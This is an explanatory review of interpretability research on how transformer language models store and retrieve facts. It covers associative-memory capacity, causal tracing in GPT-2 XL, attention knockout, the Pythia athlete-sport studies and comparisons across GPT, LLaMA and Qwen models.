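A layer with two neurons and two outputs shows how this works. The outputs are scores for Seattle and Rome, and the layer has to store the locations of the Space Needle and the Colosseum. The simplest way to build W is to multiply each value by its key and add the results:

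W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

Under this rule, called the Hebbian rule, an input q produces the output v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q), so each stored answer contributes in proportion to how much its key overlaps with q. Suppose the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). The Colosseum's key could be (0, 1), which doesn't overlap with the Space Needle's, or (0.6, 0.8), which does.

| Keys | How W is built | Scores for the Space Needle | Scores for the Colosseum |
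|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Hebbian rule | Seattle 1, Rome 0 | Seattle 0, Rome 1 |
| Overlapping | Hebbian rule | Seattle 1, Rome 0.6 | Seattle 0.6, Rome 1 |
| Overlapping | Pseudoinverse | Seattle 1, Rome 0 | Seattle 0, Rome 1 |

With overlapping keys, the Hebbian memory still gives the right answers, but by a smaller margin, and adding a third subject can cause an error. Suppose we add the Pantheon, which is also in Rome, and its key also has an overlap of 0.6 with the Space Needle's. Rome then scores 1.2 when the input is the Space Needle, and the memory gives the wrong city.

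The pseudoinverse removes the interference in the two-subject case without giving each fact its own neuron. The first neuron adds a multiple of (1, 0) to the output, so it looks like a Seattle neuron, but it is also active for the Colosseum, where it adds 0.6 to Seattle's score. The second neuron adds (−0.75, 1.25) scaled by its activation of 0.8, which cancels the 0.6 and gives Rome a score of 1. Someone who labelled the neurons one at a time would miss this cancellation.

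Real models show some sign of such mixing. In at least 68% of the examples that Geva and colleagues examined, the top-ranked token for a layer's output differed from the top-ranked token for every neuron in that layer.

### How many facts can a matrix hold?

If the keys are orthogonal, a matrix with d inputs can store only d facts, because d dimensions have room for only d perpendicular directions. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that with random, slightly overlapping keys, a d × d matrix can store a number of facts proportional to its number of weights, d², apart from logarithmic factors.

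This works because the output doesn't have to equal the stored value exactly. The correct answer only needs a higher score than every other answer. A rough calculation with the Hebbian rule shows why the limit is near d²:

1. The correct answer gets a score of about 1.
2. Two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√d.
3. Another fact affects a wrong answer's score through two such overlaps, one between keys and one between answers, so its contribution is about 1/d.
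4. These contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so N facts produce interference of about √N/d.

The interference therefore stays small as long as N is well below d². The logarithmic factors arise because the correct answer's score must exceed the highest of many competing scores.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the exact limit for the best possible matrix. If p is the number of facts, each with its own answer, then for large d

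p · ln p = d²/2

For d = 1,000, this gives about 46,500 facts, compared with 1,000 for orthogonal keys. The formula is only approximate at finite sizes, and trained matrices stored more than it predicts. The Hebbian rule gives correct answers high scores on average, but with wide variation, whereas the best matrix raises each correct score just above the level the strongest competitors reach.

Nichani and colleagues proved that the capacity of an MLP with m neurons grows roughly in proportion to md, which is again the number of weights. A design that dedicates neurons to particular subjects and answers is much less efficient. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes such a design with orthogonal embeddings. It needs three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer, or 300,000 neurons for 1,000 subjects and 100 answers.

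### Bits per parameter

Trained language models also store facts roughly in proportion to their size. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and calculated how much information the models had learned. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together contain about 47 bits. When the models had seen each fact 1,000 times, they stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold about four million biographies. When the models had seen each fact 100 times, they stored 1 bit per parameter.

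The linear growth is better established than any particular constant, since other studies give different values. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for small transformers trained on random labels. The limit for a single matrix from Giorlandino and colleagues works out at about 0.7 bits.

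These figures don't show that the facts are in the MLPs. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even models without MLP layers stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either the attention matrices or the MLP, provided whichever it uses has enough parameters. Finding where a particular model stores its facts requires experiments inside that model.

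### Building an MLP that stores facts

To study fact storage, some researchers calculate an MLP's weights directly from a list of facts. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) use an encoder to turn each key into a short code and a linear decoder to expand the code into an output that gives the right answer the highest score. Their MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues.

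*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces interference with a gated MLP that approximately squares the overlap between keys. In the Pantheon example, each overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.36, so Rome's score for the Space Needle falls from 1.2 to 0.72 and Seattle again has the highest score.

They also calculated how far the correct answer stays ahead of its closest competitor. For F facts with evenly spread keys and values, this margin is at least

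1 − C · √(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. To keep the margin positive, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to F log F. No MLP can do better than this if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, because picking one of F answers takes about log F bits and there are F facts to store.

A barely positive margin is enough for an MLP on its own, but an MLP inside a transformer needs a larger one because attention also picks up a little of the surrounding text, so the vector that reaches the MLP is never exactly the stored key. Garcia and colleagues found that a transformer could use the stored facts reliably only when the margin was comfortably above zero. Dugan and colleagues also found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP holds and how easily a transformer can use them.

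These constructions prove that an MLP can store facts very efficiently without a separate neuron for each one, but not that training finds the same solution. The most efficient MLPs that Garcia and colleagues built still needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained ones. Their paper also proves that almost any MLP is equivalent to a Hebbian memory with suitably transformed keys, but this result is as general as the key-value formula, so it doesn't help much in working out what a particular model has learned.

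Dugan and colleagues devised a measure of how easy it is to tell a set of answer vectors apart. The measure predicted how large an MLP must be to store a set of facts, for both trained and constructed MLPs. This is some evidence that both kinds face the same constraint, although they could still deal with it in different ways.

Garcia and colleagues also replaced the MLP in a one-layer transformer with one that stored a revised set of facts, and the transformer gave the new answers almost perfectly. The facts were certainly in the MLP, because the researchers had put them there. An ordinary language model has many layers, and training determines where it stores a fact. The constructions also start with a single vector for each subject, whereas a language model receives a name like "The Space Needle" in several pieces and must first build the key from them.

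## How does a stored fact get from the subject's name to the answer?

In the most closely studied models, early and middle MLP layers add facts about the subject to the residual stream at the last token of its name. Later attention heads then carry the answer to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Experiments since 2023 have kept this outline but found that the heads often also carry facts the prompt didn't ask for, and that some heads seem to store facts themselves.

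### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues based their account on causal tracing, which runs a model three times on the same prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the procedure is:

1. Run GPT-2 XL normally and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves.
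3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved vector, h(i, l), at position i and layer l. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If P is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of h(i, l) = P(corrupted, with h(i, l) restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect is how much the probability of the correct answer drops when the subject's name is obscured. The indirect effect is how much of that drop restoring a single vector reverses.

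Meng and colleagues averaged the total and indirect effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a vector at the last token of the prompt helped a lot in the late layers, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from that position. Restoring one at the last token of the subject's name also had a strong effect, unexpectedly, in much earlier layers. The indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, nearly half the total effect.

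Meng and colleagues count layers from zero, so the relative depth of the peak is 0.33. The size of the peak is less certain than its location. The paper's appendix gives the restored probability at the peak as 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points. The best layer also varies between prompts. Choosing the most effective vector at the subject's last token separately for each prompt raised the average probability to 19.5%.

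The subject's last token might stand out only because it is the last one corrupted with noise. To check this, Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller, but the subject's last token still stood out.

Individual prompts sometimes differ from the average. The decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", in a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and "Windows" in one about the maker of Windows Media Player. The model apparently retrieves a fact as soon as it has processed enough of the name, which is usually at the name's end.

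### Which part of the layer does the work?

A restored residual stream vector contains the outputs of both attention and MLPs, so Meng and colleagues also restored the two kinds of output separately. Restoring a single MLP or attention output did almost nothing, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the prompt's last token, attention outputs had the larger effect.

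The MLP peak at layer 17 refers to a window from layer 13 to layer 22. The result is good evidence that MLPs in this region contribute to recall, but it gives no reason to think that any single one stores a given fact.

The severing test shows whether the MLPs compute something that the restored vector doesn't already contain. Suppose researchers restore the clean vector at "le", the last fragment of "Needle", at layer 5. Normally, the MLPs above layer 5 would process this clean vector. In the severed version, the researchers hold those MLPs' outputs at "le" to their values from the corrupted run. If restoring the vector still recovers the answer "Seattle", the vector must already have contained the information required to produce it. Otherwise, the recovery depended on the MLPs above.

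When the researchers severed the MLPs, the effect disappeared for the lowest layers but hardly changed for higher ones. Severing attention in the same way produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. A low-layer vector seems to identify the landmark, and the middle MLPs then have to turn that vector into facts about the landmark.

One weakness is that the frozen MLPs still add outputs computed from a garbled name. A vector restored at a low layer receives more of these outputs than one restored higher up, so interference could account for part of the lost effect.

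Meng and colleagues concluded that each middle MLP takes in a representation of the subject and adds some of the subject's properties, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, and tested this with ROME, a method that edits one MLP's weights.

### Attention knockout

Causal tracing finds vectors that are sufficient to restore an answer, but it doesn't follow information from one position to another. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) does this with attention knockout, which blocks particular attention connections by setting their scores to minus infinity, so that their weights after the softmax are zero. If blocking attention from "downtown" to the subject ruins the prediction at certain layers, the model must be moving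 important information from the subject to "downtown" at those layers.

They blocked several neighbouring layers at once, because information that can't cross at one layer may cross at the next.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 48 | 28 |
| Facts tested | 1,209 | 1,199 |
| Layers blocked at a time | 9 | 5 |
| Facts where some attention layer's output favoured the answer most | 68.2% | 76.7% |
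| The same for MLP layers | 31.3% | 41% |

Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the last token receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

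The size of these drops is partly an artefact. GPT-style models depend heavily on attending to the first position in the text, whichever token is there, and in many of the prompts that token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first position intact, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. The two peaks stayed at different depths.

### What the subject's vector contains

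To see what the prompt's last token picks up from the subject, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". To measure this subject enrichment, they calculated the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the shares at the other positions they compared.

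They then removed ten consecutive MLP or attention layers at the subject's last token and measured the share again at layer 40. Removing the early MLPs reduced the share by about 88%, while removing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

This puts the main part of the lookup somewhat earlier than causal tracing did, which may be due to the difference in methods. A clean vector from layer 15 includes everything that the layers below it added, so its effect can peak after much of the lookup is over. Removing the early MLPs may exaggerate their role in storing facts, because those layers also do general processing that later layers rely on. Another experiment by Geva and colleagues shows how much the first layer alone can matter. They gave later attention layers outdated vectors for the words outside the subject. Attention retrieved the answer for 5% of the facts when these vectors were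 raw embeddings and for 59% when they came from just after the first layer.

### Extraction

An enriched subject vector holds many attributes, but only one answers the prompt. To find where the model extracts that attribute, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer's output at the last token. They counted an extraction event whenever the top token matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, attention produced an extraction event for 68.2% of the facts, mostly in the upper layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%.

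When an extraction event occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the logit lens reading of the subject's vector, so the heads weren't just copying the subject's most prominent attribute. Extraction depended on enrichment. Giving the attention layers an early version of the subject's vector cut the extraction rate by up to half.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" describes this step as a query, in which the last token's vector, which already contains the relation, is used to retrieve the matching attribute from the subject's vector. This is the least supported part of the paper's account, since none of these measurements shows a head choosing a different attribute because the relation changed.

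### Facts stored in attention heads

An attention head can read "Seattle" from the subject's vector without storing the link between Seattle and the Space Needle in its own weights. Attention weights can also store such associations, so Geva and colleagues checked whether the OV circuits of individual heads linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. They found such a head for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J.

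In GPT-2 XL, about 150 attention heads held links between subjects and their attributes, mostly in layers 24 to 45. One head in layer 37 linked "iPod" to "Apple". Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their weights held hundreds of associations. Some of these associations, such as "Sven" to "Swedish" and "stadt" to "Germany", are closer to good guesses than to facts about a person or place.

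Geva and colleagues conclude that attention stores facts too, contrary to the common view that only MLPs do. But their test feeds each head a bare token embedding, while in a real run the head receives an enriched vector. Embeddings also contain some facts, so a head that links "iPod" to "Apple" may only make a connection in the embedding more explicit. For about 70% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL, no head had the link in its weights, as one would expect if most heads read attributes that MLPs have added.

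MLPs also have more parameters for storing facts. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, points out that only an attention head's value and output matrices can recall facts in this way. These matrices make up about a sixth of a standard transformer's parameters, while MLPs make up two thirds. Attention could therefore store a substantial minority of a model's facts, but probably not most of them.

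### How the model looks up an athlete's sport

These studies average over many kinds of fact. In *Fact Finding* (2023), a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda studied one kind in detail, which sport an athlete plays. They gave Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. They included only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

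A name like this requires the model to combine tokens, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" identifies the player alone. The team found that the work divides fairly cleanly by depth, counting layers from zero:

- Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the earlier tokens of the name to its last token.
- MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a representation of the athlete, from which a simple linear probe can read the sport.
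- Head 20 in layer 16, along with some later heads, attends from the end of the prompt to the last token of the name and promotes the sport.

They tested this by replacing parts of the model with simpler versions and checking whether it still gave the correct sport. They replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a probe that needed no training, because they built it from head 20's OV weights and the unembedding matrix.

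| What remained of the model | Right sport |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything up to layer 16, with the probe reading the sport | 98% |
| Only the name as input, no attention outputs from layer 2 on, and as many MLPs as helped | up to 94% |
| The same, stopping after layer 6 | 85% |

The last two rows show that the lookup depends on little besides the athlete's name. Even when the prompt doesn't mention sport, the athlete's sport appears in the vector at the surname, and the later attention layers are mostly unnecessary for putting it there. This supports the idea that enrichment happens before the model has any information about which fact the prompt requests. But the evidence covers only three sports, and for a famous athlete the sport may be the most obvious fact to look up.

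### Why the lookup was hard to read

The Google DeepMind team then tried to explain how the neurons in those five MLPs perform the lookup, and reported that they mostly failed. Their simplest hypothesis was that single neurons detect combinations of tokens. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), where each term is 1 if that token is present and 0 otherwise, is active only for the full name. It could then output every fact the model stores about Michael Jordan in one step.

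To test for this, they measured how far a neuron's activation a departs from simple addition:

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(Michael Smith) − a(Keith Jordan) + a(Keith Smith)

The ideal neuron above has an excess of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A neuron that only adds the evidence from the two names has an excess of 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Many of the neurons that directly promoted the right sport had a positive excess, but in the median case only about 23% of it arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input, so earlier MLPs had done much of the combining.

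Two other results counted against the hypothesis. Cutting the connections between the five MLPs hurt performance, although under the hypothesis they should have been able to work independently. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time and tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, different neurons mattered for different facts. Only two of the facts, the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games, had much overlap in the neurons that mattered.

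The team's other hypothesis was that the first few MLPs scramble each name into a nearly unique code and the later ones look the code up. Scrambling would prevent false matches, because a neuron that adds up evidence from separate name tokens and responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also respond to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The MLPs did go 60–70% of the way towards breaking this additive structure. But under pure scrambling, a probe could not read the sport until the lookup began, whereas the probe's accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, so even the early layers must have learned something about particular athletes.

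One neuron in layer 5 was easy to interpret. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron was active on unrelated text, including the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links".

This failure fits the view of an MLP as one matrix with many overlapping facts better than the view of each neuron as a separate memory. The team could still have missed some structure. But names give few clues to the sports people play, so a tidy solution may have offered little advantage during training.

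### Partial answers that add up

Geva and colleagues describe attention as extracting the one attribute that the prompt asks for. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the heads of Pythia 2.8B more closely and found that most are less precise than that. They used 106 prompts covering ten relations and measured how much each component directly raises or lowers the logit of each possible answer. They also split each head's contribution into parts from the subject and the relation.

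Four kinds of component contributed at the last token:

| Component | What it promotes for "The Colosseum is in the country of" | Share of the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome | 18% |
| Relation heads | Countries in general | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% |
| MLPs | Countries in general | 30% |

The shares are averages over the whole dataset and leave out several components that worked against the right answer.

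Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the subject heads add 2 to Italy and 2 to Rome, and the relation heads add 2 to Italy and 2 to Spain. Each group alone leaves Italy tied with another candidate, but together they give Italy 4 and the others 2 each. The model's actual ranking for this prompt fits this pattern. Italy came first, followed by Albania, which is another country, and then Rome, which is another fact about the Colosseum.

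Subject heads promote the same facts even when the prompt is about something else. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head that extracts sports still promotes "basketball". One head in layer 22 attends strongly to the names of basketball players whatever the prompt is about, and less to the names of other athletes. Head 20 in layer 16, the main extraction head in *Fact Finding*, is a subject head.

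Removing the direct contribution of any of the four groups raised the loss for every relation in the test, but the amounts varied widely. Without the direct contribution of relation heads, the loss rose by 710% for "is in the country of" but by only 11% for "has the primary macronutrient of". *Summing Up The Facts* is therefore better evidence that all four mechanisms exist than that each contributes a fixed share. Chughtai and colleagues also acknowledge that the boundaries between the kinds of head are somewhat arbitrary. They count a head as a subject head if its contribution from the subject is more than ten times its contribution from the relation.

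These results weaken the idea that the relation acts as a query. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few cases where a head attended more to the subject when the relation matched the facts it extracts. More often, the relation narrowed the answer by promoting a whole category of answers. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the range of a relation's possible answers predicts how concentrated information about that relation is in individual heads.

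Larger models may combine subject and relation earlier. In Pythia 6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that promoted the right sport for each athlete while attending only to the relation. When they stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete. Some information about the athlete had evidently already moved to the word "sport", so the answer doesn't always travel directly from the subject to the last token.

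### Why word order matters

The MLPs at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", can use the relation only if it comes before the name, as in "The city that is home to the Space Needle is". In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the relation comes after the name, so the model can use it only at later positions.

Studies of word order support this only in part. Geva and colleagues found that subject information reached the last token in the same range of layers whether the subject came at the start of the prompt or later. When the relation came first, blocking it did more damage and the effect spread across all layers, but the model's dependence on the first position could explain that. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) tested templates such as "Tell me that the <relation> of <subject> is". The relation still affected the last token before the subject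 did, but the gap was much less clear than with the subject first.

Other tests don't always show the order of the two stages either. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) used attention knockout on English and non-English prompts and found that the relation and the subject both reached the last token in layers 10 to 20.

Stronger evidence that earlier words can change the lookup comes from facts that vary over time. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer depends on a year that comes before the name. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, predictions got worse when the name's tokens could not attend to the year in the early-to-middle layers, and also when the last token could not attend to the year from the middle layers onwards. The year therefore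 affects the answer both through the subject and directly.

Niwa and colleagues then took the vector at the end of the player's name from a prompt with one year and put it into the same prompt with another year. The logit of the first year's team rose, the logit of the second year's team fell, and the logits of the player's other teams barely changed. A general "2010" signal estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect. So the model had started to select the right team while still processing the subject, rather than only attaching a date to the name.

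The relation came after the name in these prompts. Changing it altered which heads read the subject's vector, far more than changing the year did. The heads most sensitive to the relation also helped produce the right answer. At least in larger models and on prompts that open with five worked examples, this supports part of the query idea, for which Chughtai and colleagues had found little evidence.

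Removing the worked example before an athlete's name made little difference to the lookup, so earlier context doesn't always matter. The model plausibly looks up stable facts from the name alone and uses earlier context when the right answer depends on it.

When the relation comes after the subject, some of the lookup can also happen later in the prompt. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, cite earlier work in which deeper attention and MLP layers at the relation and the last token also stored facts. In their own experiments on two newer models, a typical fact needed several layers at the subject, often with gaps between them.

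### One prompt, layer by layer

Together, the two studies of Pythia 2.8B give a fairly complete account of how the model finishes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Layer numbers start at zero.

1. **Layers 0 and 1, at "Jordan".** Attention brings in information about "Michael". The vector now contains both names but doesn't yet clearly indicate a sport.
2. **Layers 2 to 6, at "Jordan".** The MLPs look up the combined name. After layer 6, a probe can read the right sport for about 90% of athletes.
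3. **Layer 13, at "of".** Head 31 attends to the relation and promotes sports in general. The same head helps with prompts about countries.
4. **Layer 16, at "Jordan" and "of".** From "of", head 20 attends to "Jordan" and promotes "basketball". At "Jordan", the same head attends to its own position and writes out the sport again, which makes it easier for later heads to use.
5. **Layers 21 and 22, at "of".** More subject heads promote "basketball", drawing partly on what head 20 wrote at "Jordan". A mixed head in layer 22 adds about 0.4 to its logit from the name and 1.0 from the relation.
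6. **Across the layers, at "of".** The MLPs promote many sports, including squash and skiing, without favouring the right one.
7. **After layer 31, at "of".** The unembedding matrix turns the sum into logits. "Basketball" has support from both the name and the relation, while "skiing" has support only from the relation.

Head 20 is at a relative depth of 0.53, where many models also have induction heads, so its depth can't show which kind of head it is. An induction head at the final "of" would attend to the token after an earlier "of" and copy it. Head 20 instead attends to "Jordan" and promotes a word that doesn't appear in the prompt.

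The prompts in *Fact Finding* sharpen the contrast, because each began with a worked example whose answer was golf. If the example was worded like the question, an induction head would have attended to "golf" and promoted the wrong sport. Chughtai and colleagues left out prompts such as "The Sydney Opera House is in the city of", because a model can get the right answer by copying "Sydney" from the name.

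## Do other models and methods place facts at the same depth?

Other models and methods broadly agree on the depth. In newer models, as in GPT-2 XL, the layers that matter most at the subject's name are in the first third of the stack, and often in the first quarter. Models differ more in which component matters there. Early attention seems to contribute more in Qwen models than in most GPT and LLaMA models. Some of the disagreement about depth also comes from the methods, because a model can recognise a name, finish processing it and make the answer readable at different layers.

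### Seventeen models from four families

The first accounts of factual recall came from experiments on GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended those experiments to 17 models: five from the GPT family, three LLaMA models, five Qwen 2.5 models, and four DeepSeek models derived from Qwen or LLaMA models. The samples contained 100 facts that the models already predicted correctly, a tenth of the number Meng and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL, so small differences between neighbouring layers may be noise.

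The first test applied causal tracing separately to attention and MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name. In the GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP layers generally had the largest effects. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects.

Choe and colleagues used a Gini coefficient to measure how evenly the layers shared these effects. It is 0 if every layer contributes equally and close to 1 if a single layer contributes nearly everything. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model of the same size, the effect of attention was highly concentrated and peaked in the fourth of 28 layers. That is a relative depth of 0.14, or 0.18 if "fourth" means layer 4 counting from zero.

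They then applied the severing test to the layers with the most concentrated effects. They restored the clean vector at the subject's last token but kept one component's output fixed at its value from the noisy run.

| Model | Loss of effect, attention severed | Loss of effect, MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek, based on Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

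By this test, MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models, and attention matters least in the two models where causal tracing had made it look important.

A third test again suggested that attention matters. Choe and colleagues set the outputs of attention or MLPs at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers, then measured subject enrichment much as Geva and colleagues had. They used a separate language model to determine whether two words were similar enough to count, rather than requiring exact matches with words from Wikipedia. At the chosen threshold, "combat" matches "fight", but "movie" narrowly fails to match "cinema". Zeroing early attention outputs greatly reduced the number of related words in the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

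### Why did severing and knockout disagree?

Choe and colleagues think severing understates the role of attention. Information can reach a token through many heads and layers, so corrupting one attention layer leaves other routes open. An MLP works on one position at a time, so it is harder to bypass. Choe and colleagues therefore trust the knockout result more, and conclude that Qwen models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention.

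The two tests also intervene on different parts of the process. Early attention may gather the pieces of "Space Needle" at the last token, where MLPs then look up the landmark. Severing starts from a clean vector, which may already contain the gathered name. Corrupting attention after that point would do little damage, while corrupting the MLPs would prevent the lookup. Knockout removes attention's contribution, so the last token may never receive the full name. In that case, both results would be right without attention storing any facts.

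Knockout also removes everything else that attention contributes at that token, including information unrelated to the subject. The knockout experiment scores a broad set of related words, whereas the severing experiment measures the probability of one answer. The word score can drop without an equal drop in that probability.

### Does early attention store facts or assemble names?

Causal tracing can't settle where a model stores its facts. In the noisy run, the model has no clean copy of the subject's name. If a researcher restores an attention output that only identifies the Space Needle, the MLPs above can use it to find "Seattle". The attention output then has a large effect even if its weights contain no facts about the landmark.

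Google DeepMind's study of athletes provides good evidence that attention assembles names in the first two layers of Pythia 2.8B. In Beckmann's idealised account of the next step, the first matrix of an MLP recognises "Michael" and "Jordan" as a pair, and the second matrix adds facts such as "plays basketball". Recognition and recall could therefore happen within one MLP layer, but only after attention has supplied the first name.

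Choe and colleagues tested the name-assembly explanation by repeating causal tracing on 100 prompts whose subjects were a single token. If early attention mattered because it assembles names from several tokens, its effect should have shrunk on these prompts. It remained stronger in the two Qwen-based models they tested than in the GPT models. They conclude that the reliance on early attention is an intrinsic property of Qwen.

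This is good evidence that attention does more than join the pieces of a name, but weaker evidence that it stores facts. An attention head can attend to its own position, so even for a one-token subject it can write a transformed copy of the token into the residual stream. That copy might contain facts or only put the token into a form that later MLPs can use, and restoring it would help in either case. To show storage, researchers would need to find links between subjects and answers in the heads' weights, as Geva and colleagues did for some later heads in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues did not look for such links.

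The line between Qwen and the other families is also less sharp than the averages suggest:

- In GPT-2 Large, early attention made a significant contribution in causal tracing.
- In LLaMA 3.2 3B, causal tracing showed no clear role for attention at the subject's last token, but knocking out early attention caused a clear drop.
- In the DeepSeek model based on Qwen 7B, the knockout results were inconsistent.

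Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type, and vocabulary size, but no single factor explained the pattern. For example, LLaMA 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B have the same attention type and similar vocabulary sizes, but a different component dominates in each.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found a role for early attention outside the Qwen family too. They used attribution patching, which approximates the effect of restoring an output without actually restoring it. For each component, the score is

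|g · (clean output − corrupted output)|

where g shows how sensitive the model's prediction is to that output. In every language model they tested, including Llama and Qwen models, both attention and MLPs had high scores in early layers at the subject's tokens. Both also had high scores in middle-to-late layers at the last token of the prompt. The score covers all the subject's tokens and ignores whether a component helps or hurts the answer, so it doesn't contradict Choe and colleagues on which component matters more. But it does suggest that early attention is a normal part of recall.

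### What happens when the subject arrives late?

Researchers can use models that answer questions about images to test whether recall depends on the early layers. Many of these models feed the output of an image encoder into an existing language model. For example, the input might be a photo of a glacier and a question about which country it is in. The model has to recognise the glacier before it can recall anything about it.

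Venhoff and colleagues compared the accuracy of 14 vision-language models on factual questions about images with accuracy on text versions of the same questions. They discarded every question where the model misidentified what the image showed, so poor recognition could not explain the results. Eleven of the 14 models still recalled facts less accurately from images than from names. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for instance, answered 28% of questions correctly, while the language model it was built from answered 44% correctly.

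The researchers then trained probes on each layer's residual stream to identify what was in the image. In three LLaVA models, which had lost a lot of accuracy, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply only between the middle and late layers. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had lost little or none, the probes did well in all layers. This fits the idea that LLaVA models recognise the subject only after the MLP layers that would have looked up facts about it.

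To test this, Venhoff and colleagues took the early MLP outputs that the text-only model had computed for the name and inserted them into the LLaVA model. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on questions that only the text-only model had answered correctly, while inserting the same outputs at random positions recovered 16%. The difference supports a causal role for the early MLPs, but most of the lost accuracy was not recovered. The inserted outputs may have helped partly by identifying the subject, which the LLaVA model would otherwise have recognised only in much later layers.

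### One neuron per entity

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single MLP neurons that respond to a particular entity, such as a person or place. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" hypothesis in neuroscience, which proposes that individual brain cells can represent individual people. To find them, they used prompts about different attributes of the same entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", whereas the earlier search for knowledge neurons in BERT used different wordings of the same fact.

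They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of the name, and used 399 generic prompts to convert it into a standardised value z. They then ranked all the neurons in the model by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron with values of 9 and 11 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 100. One with values of 5 and 15 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 5, so it scores 20. The highest-scoring neuron is therefore one that responds strongly and consistently.

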